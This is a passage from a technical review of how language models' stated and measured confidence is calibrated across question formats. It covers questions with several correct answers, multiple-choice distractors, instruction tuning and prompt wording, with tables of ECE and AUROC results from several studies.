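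| Measure | 1 answer | 2 answers | 4 answers | 6 answers | Overconfidence, 1 → 6 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 | |
| Consistency-based confidence | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 | +3.3 → −25.8 |
| Semantic entropy, as confidence | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 | +12.8 → −16.5 |
| Answer logit | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 | +29.6 → +9.3 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 | +31.2 → +13.7 |
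| Verbalized, with the answer | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 | +46.8 → +30.6 |
| Verbalized, in a second prompt | 63.6 | 60.9 | 56.1 | 54.4 | +15.6 → −7.3 |

Consistency-based confidence goes from nearly matching accuracy to falling 26 points short. The total swing is 29 points, of which 15 come from lower confidence and 14 from higher accuracy. (More correct answers also make a question easier, so format and difficulty change together here.)

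Confidence fell for every method in the table, but average confidence didn't always get further from accuracy. Verbalized confidence barely moved, so its overconfidence shrank from 47 points to 31 because the model got more questions right. The answer logit had been almost 30 points too high on single-answer questions, so its fall partly cancelled that error. The smaller average error on six-answer questions is mostly luck, and it doesn't make a method with such large errors on ordinary questions safer to use.

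P(True) fell by 4 points in Llama-3.1-70B, while consistency-based confidence fell by 15. In several other models P(True) rose, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, where it went from 69.5% to 78.5%. Wang and colleagues estimated P(True) for GPT-4o by asking the true-or-false question repeatedly. It rose from 64.3% with one correct answer to 70.4% with six, while consistency-based confidence fell from 70.1% to 52.6% on the same questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, P(True) fell from 53.1% to 45.7%. Having a model judge its answers separately removes the mechanical reason for confidence to fall, but the model can still assign its answers too low a probability.

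### Why larger models lose more confidence

Larger models lost more consistency-based confidence than smaller ones in the same family.

| Family | Smaller model | Fall from 1 to 6 answers | Larger model | Fall from 1 to 6 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 5.6 points | 70B | 15.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 1.2 points | 72B | 5.6 points |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 3.6 points | GPT-4o | 17.5 points |

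Larger models started with more confidence and lost a larger share of it. The 70B Llama model lost 30% of its initial confidence, compared with 16% for the 8B model. Size does not fully explain the loss, though, since Qwen2.5-72B lost no more than the smallest Llama model.

Wang and colleagues think this happens because larger models have learned more of the answers. If six people won an award and a small model has learned of only one, its correct samples would all name that person. A large model that has learned of all six would alternate among them, so its samples would agree less and its consistency-based confidence would be lower.

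The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues measured "knowledge coverage" by grouping a model's 20 samples by meaning and counting each group whose total probability was at least 0.1. Confidence was lower on questions with higher coverage, with a rank correlation for GPT-4o of −0.82 on single-answer questions and −0.68 on six-answer questions. But the count includes wrong answers that the model gives often. At most one group can be correct on a single-answer question, so higher coverage there reflects more mistakes rather than more knowledge. Coverage and consistency also both measure how spread out the samples are, so they would correlate regardless of what the model knew.

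The correlations are also uneven. Llama-3.1-70B lost a lot of confidence, but its correlation was only −0.06 on six-answer questions, while the 8B model's was positive throughout. A more direct test would count only the distinct *correct* answers each model produces.

### How well a separate judgement ranks answers

Wang and colleagues also measured each method's AUROC, first on single-answer questions alone and then as they gradually mixed in questions with two, four and six correct answers. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

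| Method | 1 answer only | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.781 | 0.753 |
| Answer logit | 0.809 | 0.794 | 0.765 | 0.738 |
| P(True) | 0.729 | 0.701 | 0.676 | 0.667 |
| P(True), shown other sampled answers | 0.760 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.711 |
| Verbalized, in a second prompt | 0.665 | 0.661 | 0.650 | 0.639 |

Mixing formats hurts the ranking because a correct answer to a six-answer question can get a lower score than a wrong answer to a single-answer one. Consistency had the most distorted average, but it still ranked answers better on the full mixture than either form of separate judgement. P(True) had a steadier average but was worse at detecting errors to begin with. In Qwen2.5-32B, however, P(True) did better than consistency on the full mixture, with an AUROC of 0.770 compared with 0.713.

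*Why Don't You Know?* is an independent check, and its results for separate judgements are less encouraging. GPT-5 wrote two versions of each of 539 questions with several answers, and people checked and edited them. One version asks for any valid answer, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The other adds a clue that leaves only one valid answer. The study compared sixteen confidence methods on five models.

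One method shows the model its own answer in a second prompt and asks for the probability that it is correct. With GPT-4.1, this was by far the best method on single-answer questions, with an AUROC of 0.921, but its AUROC fell to 0.625 on the multi-answer versions. With Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 0.819 to 0.519, barely better than chance. Splitting probability among several correct answers can't explain these drops, because the model was judging a single answer it had already given.

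Faulty grading may explain some of the drop. The multi-answer questions come with lists of accepted answers, and the annotators' instructions don't include looking for missing ones. If GPT-4.1 confidently gave a valid answer that wasn't on the list, the grader would count it as a confident mistake. GPT-4.1 had only 44 answers marked wrong on these questions, so a few such cases would matter. But if GPT-4.1 was still as good at spotting real errors as before, about 31 of the 44 would have to be valid to account for the whole drop, which seems like too many.

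Another possibility is that mistakes on these questions are harder to recognize. For example, a model may assign about as much confidence to someone who won the right award in the wrong year as to a correct answer.

The other methods also got worse on average, though not in every model. Among the smaller models, four of the sixteen methods ranked multi-answer responses slightly better in Llama-3.1-8B, and seven did in Qwen2.5-14B. All sixteen got worse in the two largest models, as we would expect if larger models know more of the answers. But all sixteen also got worse in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, which fits that explanation less well.

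Newer reasoning models have the same problem. The study scored GPT-5.4's and GPT-5.6's confidence by how quickly accuracy improves as users discard the least confident answers, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one. The score for GPT-5.4's verbalized confidence fell from 0.625 on single-answer questions to 0.475 on multi-answer ones, and its best sampling-based score fell from 0.745 to 0.405. The score for GPT-5.6's verbalized confidence fell from 0.478 to 0.209.

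An earlier study, *MAQA* (2024), found that entropy and consistency still work as measures of uncertainty when questions have several answers. This may not conflict with the later result, because most of the questions in *MAQA* ask for all the valid answers, as in "What were the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War?" A model that knows both factions can name both every time, so its samples agree, but they split when it has to pick one.

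### Adding the probabilities back together

Wang and colleagues propose a repair called Semantic Confidence Aggregation, or SCA. Instead of taking the confidence of the most common answer, it adds up the probabilities of all the sampled answers:

score = Σ p(s), summed over the 20 samples s.

When a question has several correct answers, such as acetaminophen and ibuprofen, the probability of each should count towards the model's confidence. The full method groups the sampled answers by meaning and drops groups with very little probability, but simply summing the answers' probabilities works just as well. Answers that the model gives by chance have low probabilities and add little to the sum.

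| AUROC, Llama-3.1-70B | 1 answer only | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 4 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCA | 0.805 | 0.812 | 0.791 | 0.767 |
| Consistency | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.781 | 0.753 |

SCA was the best method on all three mixtures for this model, but it was no better than consistency on single-answer questions alone. It also led on the full mixture for four of the five other open models, all except Qwen2.5-32B, where P(True) scored 0.770 and SCA 0.738. On 500 single-answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, SCA scored 0.756 and consistency 0.780. SCA's gains are small, and its AUROC still falls as the mixture broadens.

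The formula suggests why. An answer with probability p turns up in about 20p of the samples and adds p each time, so the score is roughly 20 × Σ p², summed over the different answers. If each answer has only one wording, the two headache questions score

- Tylenol's ingredient: 20 × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 16.4
- Any headache drug: 20 × (0.3² + 0.6² + 0.1²) = 9.2

The model answers both questions correctly 90% of the time, but the question with two correct answers gets little more than half the other's score. Adding the probabilities this way doesn't correct for the probability being split between the two correct answers. SCA's small advantage probably comes from using exact probabilities, which carry more information than a count out of 20.

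Counting each distinct answer once wouldn't help either. The total would approach 1 whenever the samples covered all the likely answers, even on questions the model always got wrong. Wang and colleagues tried a version that rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Without a threshold, every question got the same score, so the AUROC was exactly 0.5.

These AUROC results show how well SCA ranks questions, not whether it is calibrated. A score such as 16.4 isn't a probability, so researchers would have to convert the scores to probabilities, using questions with known answers, before calculating ECE or a Brier score. Wang and colleagues call SCA a calibration method but report only AUROC for it.

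SCA also scores the question rather than the answer. Its sum includes the probabilities of wrong samples and is the same whether the model replies with ibuprofen, acetaminophen or something useless. To estimate the chance of being right, the sum would have to exclude invalid answers, which requires judging each one.

### Listing several answers and rating each

A model that lists several answers doesn't have to choose among them and can give each its own confidence. Without special training, however, models seem to split their stated confidence among the answers as well. One method Wang and colleagues compared asks for the most likely answers with a confidence for each, and takes the highest. This confidence fell from 81.9% on single-answer questions to 56.9% on six-answer ones in Llama-3.1-70B, and from 89.6% to 67.4% in GPT-4o. The models probably divided a total of 100% among the listed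 answers. On the full mixture of questions, Llama-3.1-70B's AUROC with this method was 0.484, slightly worse than chance.

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to do this better. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. Their model, Qwen3-8B, reasons once and then lists three different answers, each with a confidence. For a list of K answers, the reward is

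R = Σ yᵢ − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if not, and qᵢ is the model's confidence in it. The first term counts correct answers, and the second is the average Brier score over the list. With K = 1, this is RLCR, an earlier reward for single answers.

Each answer has its own squared error, so the model does best by reporting the probability that each answer is correct, and two correct answers can both get high confidence. The reward for correctness also keeps the model from lowering its calibration penalty by listing obviously wrong answers with zero confidence. With three answers, a correct one adds 1 to the reward and its calibration penalty is at most 1/3, so replacing it with an obviously wrong answer would always lower the total.

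One of the paper's examples shows what the reward asks for and what the model did. The patient is a 61-year-old man with fever and chest pain who is coughing up blood. The trained model listed pulmonary embolism at 0.45, pneumonia at 0.35 and tuberculosis at 0.20. The answer key accepts pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. The reward is therefore

2 − (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²)/3 = 1.58.

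If the model had given 0.9 to each of the correct diagnoses and 0.1 to the wrong one, it would have earned a reward of 1.99. Those confidences add up to 1.9, which the reward allows. The model's actual confidences added up to exactly 1, as if only one diagnosis could be right.

### Confidence in a set of answers

A doctor with three possible diagnoses may want to know how likely it is that at least one is right. Puri and colleagues calculate this set-level confidence in one of two ways, depending on the question.

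- If only one answer can be correct: q_set = Σ qᵢ
- If several can be correct: q_set = 1 − Π (1 − qᵢ)

In the first case, the probabilities add because the answers exclude one another. In the second, the product is the chance that every answer is wrong, so subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one is right. The second formula applies to the patient above and gives 1 − 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.71, whereas the first would give 1.0, or certainty.

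The second formula assumes that the answers are right or wrong independently, and they often aren't. If a model misreads the symptoms, all three diagnoses may be wrong. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being right, and they are always all right or all wrong. The chance that at least one is right is 50%, but the formula gives 87.5%.

Set-level ECE sorts lists into bins by q_set and compares the average q_set in each bin with the share of its lists that contain a correct answer. A low set-level ECE doesn't guarantee that the individual confidences are calibrated. For example, on questions with one correct answer, a model might always report confidences of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for its three answers, when those answers are right 20%, 70% and 10% of the time. Every list contains the correct answer and its confidences add up to 1, so set-level ECE is 0, but the model is overconfident in its first answer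 by 50 percentage points.

Set-level scores also don't allow a fair comparison between this model and one trained to give single answers. To get a list from the single-answer model, Puri and colleagues sampled it three times, and it often repeated itself. They therefore compared the two kinds of model only on their top answer. The table covers DDXPlus, a set of medical cases that can have several accepted diagnoses, and HotPotQA-Modified, a set of questions with one correct answer each. For HotPotQA-Modified, the researchers removed some or all of the text needed to find that answer.

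| Test and training | Accuracy of top answer | ECE of top answer | Brier score of top answer | Set-level ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical diagnosis** | | | | |
| One answer, rewarded for correctness | 50% | 0.34 | 0.35 | |
| One answer, rewarded for calibration too | 55% | 0.02 | 0.24 | |
| Three answers, rewarded for correctness | 42% | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Three answers, rewarded for calibration too | 43% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
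| **Incomplete context** | | | | |
| One answer, rewarded for correctness | 19% | 0.48 | 0.38 | |
| One answer, rewarded for calibration too | 17% | 0.13 | 0.16 | |
| Three answers, rewarded for correctness | 19% | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Three answers, rewarded for calibration too | 19% | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.44 |

On the medical cases, rewarding calibration nearly eliminated ECE for both kinds of model. But the three-answer model's Brier score was 0.24, barely better than the 0.245 that the constant baseline scores at 43% accuracy. Its confidence in its first diagnosis was about right on average but did little to separate correct diagnoses from incorrect ones. The same is true of the single-answer model, whose constant baseline is 0.248.

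The three-answer model's first diagnosis was also less accurate, at 43% compared with 55%. In exchange, its lists contained more correct diagnoses, an average of 0.77 compared with 0.65 for three samples from the single-answer model, and it used 510 tokens per list instead of 1,378. (The paper's formula for this average divides by the length of the list, but a score of 1.38 on another test shows that the table gives counts.)

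Single-answer training did better when context was missing, with an ECE of 0.13 compared with 0.31. Puri and colleagues found that the three-answer model tended strongly to give confidences that added up to 1. Its lists contained an average of only 0.27 correct answers, so well-calibrated confidences would have added up to about 0.27. Training allowed such low totals, since it penalized only totals above 1, but the model apparently produced them too rarely to learn that they received higher rewards.

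This habit may also make the medical results look better than they are. The lists contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses each, so confidences that add up to 1 are too high by an average of only 8 points per answer. The medical cases were therefore a weak test of whether the model can be highly confident in two answers at once.

Puri and colleagues' third test uses short programming tasks that many different programs can solve. The three-answer model's lists contained an average of 1.38 correct programs. Its top answer had an ECE of 0.37, compared with 0.53 for the single-answer model, but its accuracy was also much higher, at 48% compared with 27%. If both models were consistently overconfident, their average confidence was about 85% for the three-answer model and 80% for the single-answer model. In that case, the three-answer model was no less confident, and its higher accuracy explains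 the whole improvement in ECE.

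## Multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question

Adding answer options to a question can lower a model's ECE by raising its accuracy, even if its confidence doesn't change. Suppose "What is 952 − 55?" comes with the options (A) 887, (B) 897, (C) 907 and (D) 913. A model that can't subtract at all will now guess right one time in four.

The options also give information. A model that can only work out the last digit, 7, can reject 913 and guess among the other three, and it will be right a third of the time. A model that gets 903 can detect the mistake because 903 isn't listed. But a model that makes a borrowing error and gets 907 will find that answer listed, which may make it more confident. Wrong options (*distractors*) that match common mistakes can push a weak model's accuracy below 25%.

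### What guessing does to difficulty

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and picks at random on the rest. With k options,

accuracy = s + (1 − s)/k.

| Share of answers known | Accuracy, open-ended | Two options | Four options | Twenty options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 55% | 32.5% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 92.5% | 90.5% |

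If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, its expected accuracy is between 25% and 100%, so the gap between any two difficulty levels is a quarter smaller than in the open-ended version. GPT-3 scored 0% and 19% on two CalibratedMath sub-tasks. Under this assumption, it would score 25% and about 39% on four-option versions.

Guessing also adds noise to accuracy, especially on hard questions. Suppose a model knows none of the answers in one set of 100 questions and 10% of the answers in another. If the questions are open-ended, the expected difference in accuracy is 10 points, with a standard error of 3. With four options, it is 7.5 points, with a standard error of 6.4, so a researcher could easily miss it.

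The floor also makes the hard-easy effect look milder. A model that always reports 80% confidence is overconfident by 80 points on open-ended questions it knows nothing about, but by only 55 points if those questions offer four options. To compare tasks, Kadavath and colleagues removed the floor by rescaling accuracy to (accuracy − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k), which gives s in the formula above. Calibration scores still require raw accuracy, since 25% is the right confidence for a blind guess among four options.

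### Confidence over a closed list

When a question has lettered options, researchers can measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the letters. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) rescales the probabilities of A, B, C and D to add up to 1 and takes the highest as the model's confidence. With four options, this confidence can't be lower than 25%, which is also the accuracy expected from random guessing.

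Verbalized confidence can fall below chance. Terranova and colleagues found that models sometimes stated a confidence below 25% on four-option questions. This is incoherent if exactly one option is right and the model has picked the one it considers most likely, because that option must have a probability of at least 25%.

Consistency-based confidence can be too high even when a model is guessing. If a researcher draws ten samples on a four-option question and uses the share of the most common letter as the confidence, that share is at least 30%. For a model that picks letters at random, it averages 42%, while accuracy is 25%. The model looks overconfident by 17 points only because the researcher uses the same samples to select the answer and to measure its frequency. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) proposes a version that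 does these two steps separately, which should remove this bias.

Terranova and colleagues compared these methods on 23 open models, using the same 1,000 exam questions in each of seven languages. Letter probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling, then phrases such as "probably", which the researchers converted to numbers based on how people interpret them. Stated percentages were the worst. When a model had to add a phrase like "probably" to its answer, the average ECE of its letter probabilities was 0.28, compared with 0.11 when it only had to answer.

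Without the options, the phrases were better calibrated than the token probabilities. In a check on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, the phrases had an ECE of 0.49, compared with 0.54 for the average token probability of the written answer. Both are very poor, so this is weak support for using phrases. It mostly shows that token probabilities lose their advantage when an answer is no longer a single letter.

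The formats also differ in grading. A program can check a multiple-choice letter unambiguously, whereas researchers often grade free text by its overlap with a reference answer or by asking another model. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) used only multiple-choice questions, partly because these methods of grading free text often disagree, sometimes enough to reverse a study's conclusion.

### Lettered options before and after instruction tuning

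The models that Kadavath and colleagues found to be well calibrated in 2022 were pretrained to predict text, with no further training as assistants. Calibration improved as model size increased from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, and when the prompt included five worked examples. Calibration error had no noticeable correlation with accuracy above chance across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, so the good calibration was not just a result of easy tasks.

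Replacing the last option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and made the models' confidence in the new option much less well calibrated. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and giving it twenty worked examples didn't help.

An ordinary multiple-choice question only requires a model to pick the most plausible option. When "none of the above" is included, the model must also judge whether the most plausible option is correct. If the choices for 952 − 55 are 877, 907, 913 and "none of the above", a model may correctly identify 907 as the closest of the three numbers and still be wrong to choose it, because the answer is 897. Good calibration on ordinary multiple-choice questions is therefore evidence that a model can compare answers, which is easier than judging each one by itself.

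That can't be the whole explanation, because the largest model was also well calibrated when it judged whether a single proposed answer was true, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. Half of those answers were correct, and the rest were wrong options picked at random. A bias against the phrase "none of the above" itself probably caused some of the miscalibration.

Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes a model more likely to give responses that people prefer. These models looked badly calibrated, but dividing their raw scores by a *temperature* of 2.5 before turning them into probabilities mostly fixed this on three tests. If a model gives one option 97% and the other three 1% each, this adjustment lowers the 97% to about 68% without changing which option ranks highest.

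*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared newer models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. It used lettered MMLU questions and tested the tuned models with and without the chat template, the hidden markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE.

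| Model | Pretrained | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8%, 0.07 | 68.8%, 0.12 | 69.1%, 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0%, 0.06 | 78.6%, 0.08 | 79.3%, 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7%, 0.04 | 69.8%, 0.24 | 73.0%, 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4%, 0.04 | 82.1%, 0.11 | 83.2%, 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5%, 0.06 | 57.0%, 0.38 | 58.1%, 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0%, 0.10 | 74.4%, 0.22 | 74.5%, 0.25 |

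Tuning raised every model's accuracy and worsened every model's ECE, so lower accuracy can't explain the damage, and neither can the format. The tuned Gemma 3 4B has an ECE of 0.42 and gets 42% of the questions wrong, which is what near-certainty about every answer would produce. (The paper describes an ECE that covers all four options. A model that was certain of one option each time would then score only about 0.21, so these figures seem to cover just the chosen answer.)

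Terranova and colleagues also found that tuning worsened the calibration of letter probabilities and repeated sampling, although both measures became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Tuning improved verbalized confidence in their study but worsened it in the study by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. Terranova and colleagues had models rate the answer they gave, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had them rate all four options in turn, three of which were always wrong. A tuned model may be better at following the instruction to state its confidence and still be too willing to endorse any answer it is shown.

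### The same questions with and without distractors

In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) gave nine models factual questions with and without distractors. Distractors raised accuracy and lowered ECE, which could suggest that models answer more carefully when shown alternatives.

The scores on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, suggest otherwise. A model's accuracy and ECE add up to about 0.8 both with and without distractors. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, so this sum equals its mean confidence. The models apparently remained about 80% confident even though the answer options made the questions much easier. If so, nearly all of the improvement in ECE came from higher accuracy.

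Guessing on multiple-choice questions can substantially lower a model's ECE. A model that knows 30% of the answers and always reports 80% confidence has an ECE of 0.50 on open-ended questions. If the same questions have four options and the model guesses randomly when it doesn't know the answer, its accuracy rises to 47.5% and its ECE falls by 35%, to 0.325, even though it knows no more than before.

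Both of Chhikara's prompts contained the same example confidence scores, which may have kept the models' confidence near the same level. Prompts without examples would better test whether answer options make models more or less confident.

Distractors also led models to get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without options, and an overall gain in accuracy hides these losses. Smaller models gained the most from distractors but, as Chhikara notes, remained badly miscalibrated. Models were persistently weak on questions about people.

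### Lists of up to sixty options

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, varied the number of answer options while asking about the same facts. Some kinds of fact had 60 candidate answers, from which they drew shorter lists. They turned each candidate into a statement, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" or "Balach Marri died in Iran", and calculated the probability the model assigned to it. They then rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1 and took the highest as the model's confidence.

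Both accuracy and confidence fell as the number of answer options grew. In generative models with fewer than a billion parameters, confidence fell faster, so overconfidence shrank and the mean absolute deviation (MAD) improved considerably. In some larger models, including the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, accuracy fell faster at first and MAD briefly got worse. MAD levelled off at about 15 to 20 options, and adding more did not improve it further for the larger models.

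The models assessed each candidate separately, so lengthening the list changed only the rescaling and not the original probability of each statement. The levelling-off therefore shows how many alternatives this calculation needs, and may not apply to a prompt that displays twenty options.

A comparison with FACTOR, a four-option test, supports the idea that the number of options affects calibration more than the source of the questions does. Calibration at first seemed much worse on FACTOR than on the researchers' own questions, but the difference almost vanished when they cut their own lists to five options. With five options, GPT-2 Large got 49.0% right with a MAD of 0.33, while OPT-6.7B got 49.3% right on FACTOR with a MAD of 0.32. The comparison is rough because these are different models, but other models fell along the same line.

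The phrasing of the statements also mattered. Kissling and colleagues averaged confidence over five phrasings of each fact, counting it as zero for any phrasing that led to a different answer. This reduced the MAD of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 from 0.114 to 0.034.

*Self-Ensemble*, by Xu, Wang and colleagues, reports a seemingly opposite result. It finds that as the number of choices grows, models become underconfident when they are right and overconfident when they are wrong. But even a perfectly calibrated model shows this pattern when its right and wrong answers are examined separately. Longer lists may make it harder for a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which can happen even as its average calibration improves. To correct the pattern, the paper splits the choices into smaller groups and combines the model's predictions.

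### The effect of the prompt

Studies that compare formats usually change the prompt too, and the prompt can have a large effect by itself. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the token probabilities of answers that five open models had given to each of four question sets. It changed only the text before each answer, keeping the answer, its verbalized confidence and its grade fixed.

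| Confidence measure | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer logit, after the bare question | 14.9% | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Answer logit, after the prompt that produced the answer | 73.2% | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Verbalized confidence | | 0.433 | 0.702 |

The answer logit had almost the same average ECE after the bare question as after the original prompt, but it was underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. It also ranked answers much better after the original prompt. By AUROC, verbalized confidence was therefore better than the answer logit after the bare question but worse than the answer logit after the original prompt.

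Moving the label "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference. In Kim and Kang's test, it only raised verbalized confidence's average lead in AUROC from 0.134 to 0.153. When they also told the model to give only a short guess, the answer logit led by 0.019 instead. A likely reason is that, without that instruction, a chat model would normally answer in a full sentence, so a reply that starts with "Paris" is improbable however confident the model is that Paris is the capital of France.

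Stricter grading also changed how the answer logit compared with verbalized confidence. The usual rule accepted an answer that contained the reference answer or was contained in it. Requiring an exact match lowered average accuracy from 49% to 39% on the three question sets where this was practical. With the bare question, the answer logit had mostly been too low, so the lower accuracy improved its calibration. Verbalized confidence had already been too high, so its calibration got worse. The ECE gap between them shifted by 0.181 in favour of the answer logit, although the answers and confidences were unchanged. With the original prompt, both measures were too high and the gap shifted by only 0.005.

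With lettered options, the choice of prompt mattered much less. The AUROC gap changed by 0.043 on average, compared with 0.189 for open-ended questions, and the better measure never switched. But the simpler multiple-choice prompt already asked for a letter and nothing else. When Kim and Kang started from an open-ended prompt that asked only for a short guess, the AUROC gap changed by 0.050, about the same as with letters. Most of the apparent stability of multiple choice seems to come from telling the model to be brief. (One model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, remained unstable even with letters, with the ECE gap changing by 0.343 on one question set.)

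### Whose answer is it?

Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared in the model's own reply in one version and in the user's message in the other. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more confident the models were when the answer seemed to be their own.

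| Questions and models | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU with options, six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without options, six open models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| MMLU with options, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The effect is smaller without answer options but doesn't disappear, so the multiple-choice format can't be its only cause. The effect is also contrary to chat models' tendency to agree with their users.

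Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is in it, which lowered ECE in every model they tested. On multiple-choice questions, however, they placed each of the four options in the model's reply, including ones it would never have chosen. Only a quarter of those answers were correct and the models were generally far too confident, so anything that lowered their confidence in all the answers would have improved ECE.

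The models' confidences in the four options should have added up to 100%. Their total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared in the model's own reply, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 135% and 243% when the answers appeared in the user's message. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* attributes such overconfidence to suggestibility, meaning that a model tends to accept a claim it knows little about, and corrects for it using distractors the model generates itself. For example, if a model gives 90% to 897, 60% to 907 and 30% to 887, dividing by the total of 180% lowers its confidence in 897 to 50%. This correction suits questions with one correct answer, but would bring back the splitting problem on questions with several.

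Kim and Kang found a weaker preference for a model's own answers even when nothing indicated their source. On questions a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer. It gave the correct answer an average of only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of cases it gave both the same confidence. Rewriting a correct answer in a more standard form raised confidence by 11.4 points, about twice the average gap between correct and plausible wrong answers.

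### Asking about the question or the answer

Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CritiCal*, asked models either how uncertain they were about a question or how confident they were in their answer. They conclude that uncertainty is the better calibrated of the two for open-ended questions, and confidence for multiple choice, where a model can eliminate options. The table gives ECE for uncertainty, then for confidence, for three of their models.

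| Model | Multiple-choice facts | Yes-or-no reasoning | Open-ended mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.089, 0.036 | 0.079, 0.103 | 0.521, 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.224, 0.195 | 0.283, 0.226 | 0.587, 0.609 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.331, 0.326 | 0.247, 0.261 | 0.473, 0.480 |

These results are weak evidence for an effect of format. The first and last columns fit the rule, but several of the differences are tiny. Yes-or-no questions also have a closed set of answers, yet two of the three models did better on them with uncertainty. The formats also cover different subjects, and the gap between easy facts and hard mathematics is far larger than the gap between the two ways of asking.

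CritiCal is also the name of the paper's training method. GPT-4o writes critiques of whether a smaller model's stated confidence suits its reasoning, and the smaller model trains on 2,000 of them. On the mathematics questions, this lowered the DeepSeek model's ECE for uncertainty from 0.473 to 0.405, below GPT-4o's 0.521. Despite its lower ECE, the DeepSeek model was worse than GPT-4o at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.457 compared with 0.695, and it tended to be surer of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

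### What the format itself changes

A list of options lets a model reach chance accuracy by guessing, reduces each answer to a single token, and lets the model compare answers instead of judging one alone. Together, these effects make the probabilities a pretrained model assigns to option letters about the most favourable case for calibration. Including "none of the above" as an option harms calibration, which shows how much it depends on the model being able to compare answers.

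Higher accuracy better explains most of the fall in expected calibration error (ECE) when researchers add distractors. Instruction tuning worsens calibration even when the format stays the same, and a model's bias toward its own answers persists when the options are removed. On open-ended questions, changing either the instruction or the grading rule can reverse which measure is better, verbalized confidence or token probability.

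Generated arithmetic questions would allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can match accuracy across formats by changing the difficulty. If a model gets 30% of one sub-task right without options, guessing on the rest should raise its accuracy to about 47.5% when it is given four options. The fair comparison is between this multiple-choice version and an easier open-ended sub-task on which the model also gets about 47.5%, with the same instruction to reply with the answer alone. Any remaining difference in confidence would be much easier to attribute to the options.

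## Training confidence on one set of arithmetic tasks and testing it on another

In 2022, Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to addition and subtraction questions, then tested it on questions that differed in subject, difficulty and, in one set, the number of correct answers. They wanted to know whether a model that has learned to rate its answers to one kind of question can also rate its answers to another kind, which it may get right much more or much less often. Their test questions differed from the training questions in several ways at once, although researchers can generate sets of arithmetic questions that differ only in the feature they want to study. GPT-3 is long out of date, but later researchers have trained confidence in much the same way.

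### Labels from sub-task accuracy

Lin and colleagues had GPT-3 answer 100 random questions from each of the 109 Add-subtract sub-tasks. The prompt contained no worked examples, and the model always wrote its most probable next token (*greedy decoding*). They then labelled all 100 answers in each sub-task with the share that were correct, as the confidence for those answers. GPT-3 got 59% of sums like 877 + 47 right, so every answer to such a sum had the label 59%, whether right or wrong.

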